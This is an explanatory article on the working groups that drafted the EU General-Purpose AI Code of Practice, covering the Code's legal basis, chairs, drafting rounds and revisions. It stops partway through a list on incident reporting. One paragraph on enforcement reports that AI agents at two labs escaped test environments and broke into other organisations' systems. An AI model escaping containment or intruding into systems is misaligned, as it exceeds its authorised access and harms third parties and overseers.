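# The four Working Groups that drafted the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

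## The Code of Practice and what a working group was in it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can use to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, began writing it in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its AI Office, which organised the drafting and now enforces the rules, divided the participants into four working groups, WG1 to WG4. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with different parts of managing the risks of the most capable models.

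### The rules behind the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers the models that other companies build such systems on. The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems and applications (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*). Large language models are the usual example. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is the company or body that develops a GPAI model and places it on the EU market.

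The most capable of these models carry extra duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that such models in particular could cause, such as to public health, security or fundamental rights. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). This presumption is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

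The amount of computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, so a provider whose model exceeds the threshold may challenge the presumption by arguing that the model's actual capabilities present no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

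The duties are in Articles 53 and 55. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation of its model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Both articles are short, and Article 55 gives little guidance on which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

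### Where the idea of a code came from

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the two bodies that had to agree on the law each drafted some, but neither suggested a code of practice. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose ones and leave the details to a later Commission act. The European Parliament wanted to write requirements for "foundation models" into the law.

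The idea apparently came from a third source, a non-paper (an informal position document) that the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. They objected to subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being. Codes of practice then appeared in the Act during the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Those talks have no public record, so the link to the non-paper is an inference from timing and resemblance, though a strong one.

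Article 56 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office may invite providers to help draw up the codes, while civil society, academia, downstream companies and independent experts "may support the process". The deadline was 2 May 2025, which the drafters missed by more than two months. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, which gave providers a good reason to take part.

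The AI Office devised the working groups, the Plenary and the role of chair, none of which are in Article 56. It also kept one of the subjects listed in the Article, the summary of training content, for itself. It wrote the template for that summary in a parallel process, and every provider must use the template whether or not it signs the Code.

### What signing the Code does

A provider that signs the Code and follows it has a recognised way of demonstrating compliance, but a harmonised standard would give it more. Harmonised standards are the usual instrument of EU product law. A European standards body writes these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and anyone who follows one is presumed to conform with the law. Following the Code creates no such presumption; it counts as evidence, and the Commission still judges each case. When the Code appeared, no harmonised standard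 for GPAI models existed, and the Commission had not requested one.

Providers that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties as signatories, but they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. The European Commission stated in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that signatories would have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other providers. It has also indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, that it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine, and that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore voluntary in a limited sense, since a provider that declines to sign must produce its own proof of compliance and persuade the Commission to accept it.

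For the signatures to have this effect, the Commission and the AI Board, the advisory body of representatives of the 27 member states, first had to find the Code adequate. They did so on 1 August 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, and the Commission now assesses codes of practice itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The AI Office intends to review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

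### Enforcement so far

Providers have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

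The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes a change from a cooperative approach to one in which the Office expects the preparatory work to be finished. Providers should by now have signed the Code or found another way to comply with the contents of its three chapters. Those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

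A more serious case followed in October, when the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Over the summer, AI agents at the two companies had got out of test environments and broken into the systems of other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

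The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some legal experts doubt it. Both companies have signed the Code, so an investigation could also become the first real test of how much weight adherence to it carries as evidence.

### What a working group was

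A working group was one of four thematic divisions of the Plenary, the whole body of admitted participants. Any participant could join one or more groups. Members discussed successive drafts in online meetings and could comment on them in writing, but they did not write the text or vote on it.

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs drafted the whole Code and published each draft in their own names, although the European Commission, in its call of July 2024, had described their task only as "synthesising submissions" from the consultation and from participants. They were unpaid experts whom the AI Office had chosen from among applicants. The AI Office also admitted the participants, convened the meetings, gave the chairs legal advice and put the drafts online.

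In the European standards bodies, the head of a working group prepares drafts but has to bring the members to a consensus. The chairs of the Code also prepared drafts, but they did not need consensus and sometimes adopted rules that most participants had opposed. Saying that "WG2 proposed" a measure is therefore shorthand at best, since the several hundred people who might have sat in a group never adopted a position as a group.

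Several other bodies met around the same drafts, and one of them was also a "working group".

| Body | Who belonged to it | Its part in the drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All admitted participants, with public bodies from several countries as observers | Opened the process and heard summaries of each round |
| Working groups (WG1 to WG4) | Participants who had chosen the topic | Discussed and commented on the drafts |
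| Provider workshops | Providers, chairs and vice-chairs | Gave providers a separate discussion with the authors |
| AI Board's steering group on GPAI | Representatives of member states | Met the chairs and advised |
| European Parliament's working group on the AI Act | Members of the European Parliament | Met the chairs and the AI Office during the drafting |

Providers could join the working groups like everyone else, and they also had the workshops because, according to the call, they were the "main addressees" of the Code. The AI Office undertook to share minutes with the whole Plenary. The AI Board's steering group, called the "GPAI subgroup" in the Commission's timeline, was formed only at the end of 2024, when drafting was already under way. The Parliament's working group consisted of legislators who followed how the Act was working in practice. It had no connection with WG1 to WG4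 beyond the name, and Article 56 gives Parliament no role in drawing up codes.

### One organisation's path through the process

The AI Office published its call for participants on 30 July 2024, and applicants had to complete a form by 18:00 on 25 August. A rightsholders' organisation, such as an association of literary translators, had to show that it was present in the EU and had a legitimate interest in the subject. An academic expert needed relevant expertise but no EU address. A rightsholders' organisation could also answer a public consultation, open until 18 September, whether or not it wanted to join the drafting.

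The AI Office checked the application and admitted the association to the Plenary. On 30 September its representative logged in to the opening session. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that this session was open only to eligible applicants who had met the August deadline. The association chose WG1, the copyright group, and was free to join WG4 as well.

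The group worked in rounds, and the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows the steps in one of them. On 19 December 2024, the AI Office published the second draft and opened a survey for comments. The translators' association used the survey to ask for a stricter copyright measure, and it attended the group's online meeting in the week of 13 January 2025. The following week, the chairs held a workshop with the providers and met separately with the AI Board's subgroup. The association attended neither meeting. On 27 January, the full Plenary heard a summary.

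The third draft appeared on 11 March, and the association could check whether its measure had become stricter. If it hadn't, the association could write again. The call had planned two weeks for written comments, but participants had until 30 March, nearly three weeks, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The association had no vote at any stage, so it could not insist on the change.

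### How many took part

The Commission's participation figures and the terms it used for those it counted vary slightly. It reported "nearly 1,000 attendees" at the opening session, later "more than 1000 participants" in the drafting, and, when it published the Code, input from "over 1,000 stakeholders". These are best read as a rough figure of about 1,000 for the whole Plenary. They do not show how many people commented on any particular draft. Adding up the membership of the four groups would not produce the total, because one participant could belong to several.

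Some sources also give a figure of nearly 400 approved organisations. This is probably a count of institutions and the larger figure a count of people, in which case the two are consistent. An organisation could have more than one representative, and academics and independent experts could apply in their own right. Both figures are easy to confuse with the roughly 430 responses to the public consultation of summer 2024, but responding did not make anyone a member of the Plenary or of a working group.

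## The four groups, their chairs and what each label means

The AI Office numbered the four working groups when drafting began and kept those numbers throughout, but three of the groups' names changed. The European Commission's September 2024 announcement, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, lists WG4's subject as "internal risk management and governance". The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which appeared in November, lists it as "governance risk mitigation for systemic risk". The later names in the table come from the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024.

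| Label | Name in September 2024 | Later name | Provision of the AI Act | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG1 | Transparency and copyright-related rules | Unchanged | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) for transparency, (c) for copyright | Transparency chapter and Copyright chapter, one commitment each |
| WG2 | Risk identification and assessment, including evaluations | Risk assessment for systemic risk | Article 55(1)(a), and (b) as far as it concerns assessment | Safety and Security chapter, Commitments 2, 3 and part of 4 |
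| WG3 | Technical risk mitigation | Technical risk mitigation for systemic risk | Article 55(1)(b) as far as it concerns mitigation, and (d) | Safety and Security chapter, part of Commitment 4, Commitments 5 and 6 |
| WG4 | Internal risk management and governance of general-purpose AI providers | Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk | Article 55(1)(c), with support from recital 114 | Safety and Security chapter, Commitments 8, 9 and 10 |

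The Code does not assign commitments to groups, so the last column is a reconstruction. It matches the headings of the second draft, which repeat the group names, with the final commitments on the same subjects. *AI Act Documents*, part of a reference site on the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists all the final commitments. Two commitments draw on the work of WG2, WG3 and WG4. Commitment 1 requires a Safety and Security Framework, the provider's overall plan for managing systemic risk, and Commitment 7 requires reports to the AI Office on individual models. In the second draft, the chairs kept the corresponding commitments outside the group headings.

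WG4's later name refers to reducing systemic risk through the way a company organises itself, not to "governance risk". WG3 dealt instead with changes to the model and its safeguards.

### The 13 chairs and vice-chairs

WG1 had two co-chairs and two vice-chairs. Each of the other groups had one chair and two vice-chairs. The backgrounds below are as they stood in September 2024.

| Group | Name and role | Background |
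|---|---|---|
| WG1, transparency | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | AI researcher, director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, board member of Spain's AI supervisory agency |
| WG1, transparency | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Stanford researcher on the societal impact of GPAI models |
| WG1, copyright | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Law professor in Frankfurt, former chair of the European Copyright Society |
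| WG1, copyright | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | Law professor in Ottawa, works on AI regulation and digital copyright |
| WG2 | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor of AI at the Medical University of Vienna |
| WG2 | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Oxford researcher on standards for the most advanced AI |
| WG2 | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Systems designer who helped build an evaluation team at the UK AI Safety Institute, formerly at DeepMind |
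| WG3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Computer scientist in Montréal, winner of the 2018 Turing Award |
| WG3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Head of the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit, and lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety |
| WG3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral researcher at Cambridge, co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute while a government adviser |
| WG4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | Member of the European Parliament 2009–2019, fellow at Stanford |
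| WG4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Researcher on AI regulation, formerly at the UK Cabinet Office and the consultancy EY |
| WG4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral researcher at Stanford on technical AI governance |

Only the two copyright experts were lawyers. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so WG2 and WG3 each had someone with experience of government testing. WG4's original name suggested a focus on corporate risk management, but its leaders came mainly from politics and AI governance research.

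### WG1: transparency and copyright

The transparency half of WG1 worked out what a provider must write down about its model and who may see it. The first draft had a table with one column for the AI Office and national authorities and another for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. The model's licence, for example, went to both groups. Figures on energy consumption went only to the authorities, and details of the software needed to run the model went only to the downstream providers. In the final Code, these requirements became a single commitment on documentation, with a standard form for providers to fill in.

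The copyright half dealt with providers' copyright policies. Under EU law, rightsholders can reserve their works against text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of content. A central question was how a provider's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should recognise such a reservation. The chairs first proposed that crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not collect, and that providers should take reasonable steps to avoid piracy sites. This half again produced a single commitment, to adopt and carry out a copyright policy.

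In practice, WG1 Transparency and WG1 Copyright were two groups with separate leaders and separate meetings. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists five meetings for the week of 13 January 2025. WG1 Transparency met on the Tuesday and WG1 Copyright on the Friday, while WG2, WG3 and WG4 had one day each.

The two halves also applied to different providers, because the open-source exemption covers transparency but not copyright. The chairs therefore had to give WG1 two statements of scope in the second draft. A comment about "what WG1 requires" can be true of only one half.

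### WG2, WG3 and WG4: three parts of one article

The other groups divided Article 55 between them. In their closing statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs gave a working assumption that the article would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

WG2 had to specify how a provider identifies its model's risks and judges how serious they are. Under the first draft, the provider would start by tracing the ways its model could cause harm and sorting the model's dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. The provider would then test the model during training, for instance each time the effective computation had grown fourfold, and repeat the relevant tests at least every six months after release. In the final Code, this work appears in Commitments 2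 and 3, on identifying and analysing risks, and in the part of Commitment 4 that sets criteria for acceptable risk.

WG3 covered what a provider should do once it knew the risk. Safety measures could change the model's behaviour, put safeguards around it or give other people tools to defend themselves. Security measures protected the model from theft. The section under WG3's heading also covered the decision to stop or continue development, which is now the other part of Commitment 4. Safety measures are now in Commitment 5 and security measures in Commitment 6.

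WG4 covered responsibility within the company, outside checks, incident reports, whistleblowing and what the public should be told. It had the weakest legal basis of the three. Article 55 expressly requires incident reporting but does not mention executives or boards. For those, the chairs relied on the general duty to mitigate risk and on recital 114, which mentions "accountability and governance processes". A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties. Responsibility within the company still stayed in the Code as Commitment 8, with incident reporting in Commitment 9 and further documentation and transparency in Commitment 10.

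### The 2026 study of Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026 the EU published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8. The study covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

In the first draft, the chairs had asked providers to allocate responsibility at two levels, the executives and the board. Measure 8.1 now requires them to define and assign four responsibilities:

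- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company manages systemic risk
- risk ownership, which means managing the risk itself
- risk support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and following their work
- risk assurance, which means checking whether the company's processes are adequate

The provider must describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture".

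The study interprets the measures by their wording, legal context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets priorities for carrying out each measure and offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which is useful to a company that has to turn four abstract roles into job descriptions. The checklist is advice on interpretation, however, and does not show how signatories have divided the roles so far.

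### Was this a sensible division?

Peukert, who co-chaired the copyright half of WG1, has since criticised the structure as having little support in the AI Act. WG1 combined duties that differ in scope and purpose, while three formally separate groups shared a single article that treats systemic risk management as a whole. Peukert's role gave him direct knowledge of the problem and perhaps a preference for treating copyright separately, but the final Code supports his criticism. The chairs split WG1's subject into two chapters and combined the other three groups' subjects in one. The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, had already grouped WG2, WG3 and WG4 together as the "Safety & Security Section".

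Dividing Article 55 among several groups still made practical sense. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities, protecting it from theft and organising a company's board require different expertise, and separate groups could discuss them in the same week. A single group covering all of Article 55 would have been hard to run with several hundred participants and about nine months.

The case for combining transparency with copyright is weaker, but the subjects did overlap. The first draft's copyright rules included a measure headed "Transparency", under which providers would publish the names of their crawlers and document their data sources for the AI Office. The transparency rules also covered training data, so participants interested in that topic had reason to follow both subjects.

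### Five hard cases

The headings of the first draft are the best evidence of which group a topic belonged to, because three of them repeat the names of WG2, WG3 and WG4. The evidence is clearer for some topics than for others.

The chairs put the list of systemic risks, Measure 6, in its own section. Its subject was closest to WG2's, since providers were to use the list when identifying risks. But it also determined which risks WG3's safeguards and WG4's procedures had to address, so it could not be a matter for WG2 alone.

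It was also among the most disputed parts of the Code. The first draft had six entries, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. Four specified risks remain: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a compromise and objects that the list almost entirely omits fundamental rights. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the non-profit Partnership on AI instead welcomed the Code's coverage of fundamental rights. Both have a point, because the same appendix names fundamental rights among five broad types of risk but gives them no entry of their own among the four specified risks.

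**External evaluation** is the least clear case. Independent testing before and after release was Measure 17, under WG4's heading, but Sub-Measure 10.3, under WG2's, also required "qualified third parties" to validate key results and referred to Measure 17. WG3's part required external review of a model's safety report at higher levels of severity. In the final Code, the detailed rules on independent evaluators are in Appendix 3, which covers model evaluations, so the topic moved from WG4's area to WG2's.

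**Protection of model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Sub-Measure 12.2, under WG3's heading, covered their protection, which is now in Commitment 6. The topic overlapped with WG2's work only because the required level of protection depended on how severe the provider judged the risk to be.

Measure 18, on incident reporting, belonged to WG4 and became Commitment 9. Providers can report only the incidents they notice, but monitoring released models came under WG2's heading. The final text still separates the two tasks, with monitoring in Measure 3.5.

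**Whistleblower protection.** WG4 also covered whistleblower protection, as Measure 19 of the first draft. Its legal basis was Article 87, which is outside the GPAI rules. The only specific step in that draft was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed. Whistleblowing no longer has its own commitment and is now part of Measure 8.3, on risk culture. The chairs of WG2, WG3 and WG4 considered this insufficient without EU action. In the closing statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they pointed to gaps in existing legal protection and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

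### How commentators used the labels

Participants used the group numbers partly because the process required it. According to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office invited participants to comment in writing on the sections of the draft that corresponded to the groups they had joined. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, had joined WG1.

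A comment's Working Group number did not always match its subject, so counting comments by number would misclassify some of them. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, addressed its comments on the first draft to WG2, WG3 and WG4. It put its comments on the list of systemic risks under WG2, which covered that subject, and asked for additions such as environmental impact and the displacement of workers. But it put "best-in-class" evaluations under WG3, although they came under WG2's heading, and documentation for downstream companies under WG4, although that was WG1's subject. This may be because ALLAI wrote only to the groups it had joined.

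Statements about membership also need care, because membership shows which discussions an organisation could attend but little about what it achieved there. Partnership on AI reported contributing to all four groups, but its submissions were about transparency and about safety and security, and did not mention copyright. Another participant, in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, named the two groups it had joined and described WG1 as dealing with transparency, leaving out copyright.

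The groups' members included model providers, other companies, rightsholders, academics and civil society organisations. Some published accounts wrongly say that the groups consisted of independent experts, probably because of the wording of official announcements. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), for example, credits the draft to "independent experts", meaning the 13 chairs and vice-chairs.

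The AI Office appointed the groups' leaders as individual experts who did not represent any sector, so it is also wrong to say that members of civil society led the groups. Some leaders did have ties to non-profits, including Privitera, who ran one, and Ziosi, who had founded another. *Europe gathers global experts to draft 'Code of Practice' for AI* (2024), an article on the website of ELLIS Alicante, the foundation that Oliver directs, makes the opposite mistake. It refers to "distinguished industry chairs", although the examples it gives are an AI researcher and a copyright lawyer.

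The labels have since become ambiguous in another way, because the AI Office reused them for its later code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. That code had two groups. WG1 dealt with the providers of generative AI systems and WG2 with the organisations that use them. A reference to "WG1" from late 2025 onwards that does not name the code may therefore concern watermarks rather than model documentation or copyright.

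## How three drafts became the final text

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts of the Code before the final text. After each draft they went through the same cycle, which the Commission called a drafting round:

1. The AI Office put a draft online.
2. The working groups met to discuss it.
3. The chairs held a workshop with the providers.
4. Participants sent written comments.
5. The Plenary heard a summary of the discussions.
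6. The chairs revised the text, and the AI Office published the next version.

The order of these steps varied. In November 2024 the Plenary met six days before the deadline for written comments. In January 2025 the deadline fell in the middle of the working groups' meetings. WG4 met the day after the deadline and the copyright half of WG1 the day after that, so their members had to comment in writing before their group had discussed the draft.

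At the meetings, participants could comment, ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions in online polls. The chairs also presented their work to public bodies. In the first round, according to the European Commission, they met the AI Board's steering group on 27 November, the full Board on 10 December and the European Parliament's working group on 11 December.

### The rounds, from consultation to publication

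The public consultation closed on 18 September 2024 with 427 submissions, and the Plenary opened on 30 September. The first draft followed on 14 November. The European Commission said the draft was based on the consultation and a workshop with providers. The working groups began discussing it on 18 November, so their members' comments on the text could affect only later versions.

The chairs described the *First Draft* as "light in detail" and included boxes of open questions throughout, such as which cybersecurity standards should apply and who would be a suitable outside evaluator. Participants had two weeks to reply and sent 354 comments.

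The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared on 19 December, three weeks after that deadline. In its opening statement, the chairs warned that they might not have got to the passages they had left unchanged. An unchanged passage in that draft is therefore poor evidence that the chairs had considered an objection and rejected it.

The second round included five meetings between 13 and 17 January 2025 and drew 336 written comments. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came about three weeks late, on 11 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gave no reason for the delay. The announcement opened "the last drafting round", with comments due by 30 March and a final text planned for May. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and downstream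 companies.

The final text came out on 10 July, 69 days after the legal deadline of 2 May but 23 days before the providers' duties began to apply.

| Text | Published | Written input since the previous text | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 427 submissions to the consultation | 22 measures with sub-measures, 36 pages |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 comments | 21 commitments with measures and performance indicators, 66 pages |
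| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 336 comments | 18 commitments with measures, in four documents |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Comments due by 30 March 2025 | 12 commitments with measures, in three chapters |

Some sources count three rounds of feedback and others four, and both figures are correct. Participants commented on each of the three drafts, which gives three rounds. Including the consultation before the first draft gives four. The chairs included it when they wrote in the third draft, published by the European Commission, that three rounds of feedback had already informed the text.

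### From measures to chapters

The chairs renamed the Code's parts between the first and second drafts, which makes the versions easy to misread. In the first draft, the main unit was a "measure", divided into "sub-measures". In the second, the main unit was a "commitment", and the steps under it were "measures". Measure 17 of the first draft therefore corresponds to Commitment 16 of the second.

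The second draft also introduced key performance indicators (KPIs), which were meant to show whether a provider was keeping a commitment. Some had numerical targets. For example, a large provider would share three new evaluation tools with at least five other providers or evaluators, while small companies had a lower target. Others only required a document to exist, such as a single approved copyright policy.

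The chairs removed all the key performance indicators (KPIs) from the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final version. Instead, they tightened the commitments on reporting. Signatories would have to explain to the AI Office what they had done, but would no longer have to meet numerical targets.

The third draft was also the first to be split into separate documents. One contained all 18 commitments, and the other three set out the measures for transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The final version dropped the common document, and each of its three chapters contains its own commitments and lists its own authors. The counts below come from *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy published as a service to participants and observers.

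| Chapter | Commitments | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 5 |
| Safety and Security | 10 | 32 |

The safety and security part had 16 commitments in the third draft and has 10 in the final text, but the chairs moved much of what had been in separate commitments rather than cutting it. The regular assessment of a provider's framework is now in Measure 1.3, protection against retaliation is in Measure 8.3, and notifications to the AI Office are in Measures 1.4 and 7.7. The chairs also merged documentation and public transparency into Commitment 10.

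The copyright part has had one commitment since the second draft, but the number of measures under it fell from 11 to 6 and then to 5. Some of this reduction also came from merging. For example, the first draft's rules on crawlers and search engines are now paragraphs of a single measure. However, one subject was removed.

### Copyright checks on third-party datasets

Providers train models partly on data that others have collected, and WG1 had to decide how thoroughly they should check its origin. Under Sub-Measure 3.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers would carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. The chairs encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with rightsholders' reservations against text and data mining. The sub-measure did not cover datasets that providers could download without a contract.

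Measure 2.3 of the second draft was much more detailed. For a private dataset, the provider would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances from the supplier about the copyright status of the data, lawful access to it and compliance with the limits of copyright exceptions. The provider would then check whether the assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, particularly for public datasets, it would study the dataset's description and examine random samples, but it would not have to check every work.

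The final Copyright chapter has no corresponding measure. Measures 1.2 and 1.3, which cover data collection, apply to web crawlers that a signatory uses or has others use on its behalf. Measure 1.3 addresses content that third parties have scraped independently only by stating that the commitment does not affect how EU copyright law applies to it.

A company that trains a model on a collection of books scraped by someone else still has the same legal duties, including the duty to have a copyright policy, but it no longer has a list of checks that would count towards showing compliance. This is a loss for rightsholders, because the second draft would have required large providers to document their own assessments of such datasets.

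### Large-scale illegal discrimination

The first draft's list of systemic risks, which was closest to WG2's subject, included "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". Every signatory would have had to treat such discrimination as a systemic risk.

In the second draft, the chairs kept discrimination on the list but narrowed the entry to a model's own tendencies, expressly excluding intentional misuse. The entry could cover a widely used model that rated job applicants from a minority lower because of its own bias, but not an employer who deliberately used a model to reject them. The list went from six entries to five because the chairs moved the automation of AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight.

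In the same draft, the AI Office added a box suggesting that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. It argued that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code.

In the third draft, the chairs cut the list, which no longer included discrimination, to the four risks that remain in the final text. Appendix 1.1 of the final text still mentions "non-discrimination" as one of many examples that signatories draw on when they compile a list of possible risks. Appendix 1.3 also names discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk.

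Moving discrimination off the list of specified risks changes what a provider must do. A provider must treat each of the four specified risks as systemic and define measurable risk tiers for it. For discrimination, under the final text, the provider first decides whether the risk is systemic, a judgement the first two drafts had already made. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a provider could argue that much simpler models discriminate too. That argument is not conclusive, since the legal definition was the same when the chairs put discrimination on the list.

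### Protection of model weights

WG3's rules on protecting model weights became much more specific, then lost some of that precision. In the first draft, the chairs listed types of protection, such as access control and screening for insider threats, but set no required level of security and asked participants which standards to use.

The second draft set the required security level at SL3 on a scale that runs up to SL5, developed by the American research organisation RAND. Providers would have to withstand attempted theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders. The chairs encouraged providers to aim for SL4 or above if they expected attacks by states. The third draft made SL3 "or equivalent" an explicit minimum and also referred to achieving higher levels.

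Under the final Measure 6.1, the provider defines its own "Security Goal" by specifying which attackers it intends to keep out. RAND's work on securing model weights appears only as an example of guidance that a provider can compare its protections with.

The provider's choice still has limits. The goal must cover non-state attackers from outside, which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The chairs had this kind of attacker in mind when they chose SL3, so much of that standard remained even though the label was removed. Many technical requirements also remained, including 256-bit encryption of stored weights, but a provider may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective.

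The commitment's scope narrowed. The second and third drafts protected both the model's weights and "associated assets", such as unpublished insights into how to train the model, while the detailed protections in the final appendix concentrate on the weights. A new exemption releases a provider from the whole commitment if its model is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### Outside evaluation and incident reports

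WG4's chairs turned a broad promise of outside evaluation into a rule with exceptions. Under the first draft, providers would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model, but the chairs had not yet decided when testing was necessary or who was qualified to do it.

In the second draft, a provider needed outside assessors for a particular risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The chairs explained that some participants wanted stricter rules and others wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. Providers feared that outside assessment would become a form of approval before release. In response, the chairs clarified that a provider could disagree with its assessors and did not have to follow their recommendations.

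The third draft generally required outside assessment unless a model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". Appendix 3.5 of the final text keeps that approach, with two exceptions. A provider does not need outside evaluators if its model is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It may also proceed without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

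The exceptions are clearer than in the first draft, but evaluators now only have to test the model, whereas the second draft had asked them to carry out relevant parts of the whole risk assessment. Researchers gained more freedom to publish their findings after a model's release. A performance indicator in the second draft would have let them publish after 60 days' notice, and a signatory may now normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

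WG4's rules on serious incidents became stricter in several respects. The first two drafts required providers to report "without undue delay", as the AI Act itself does. According to Zacherl's copy of the final text, the first report is normally due within a fixed time after the provider learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
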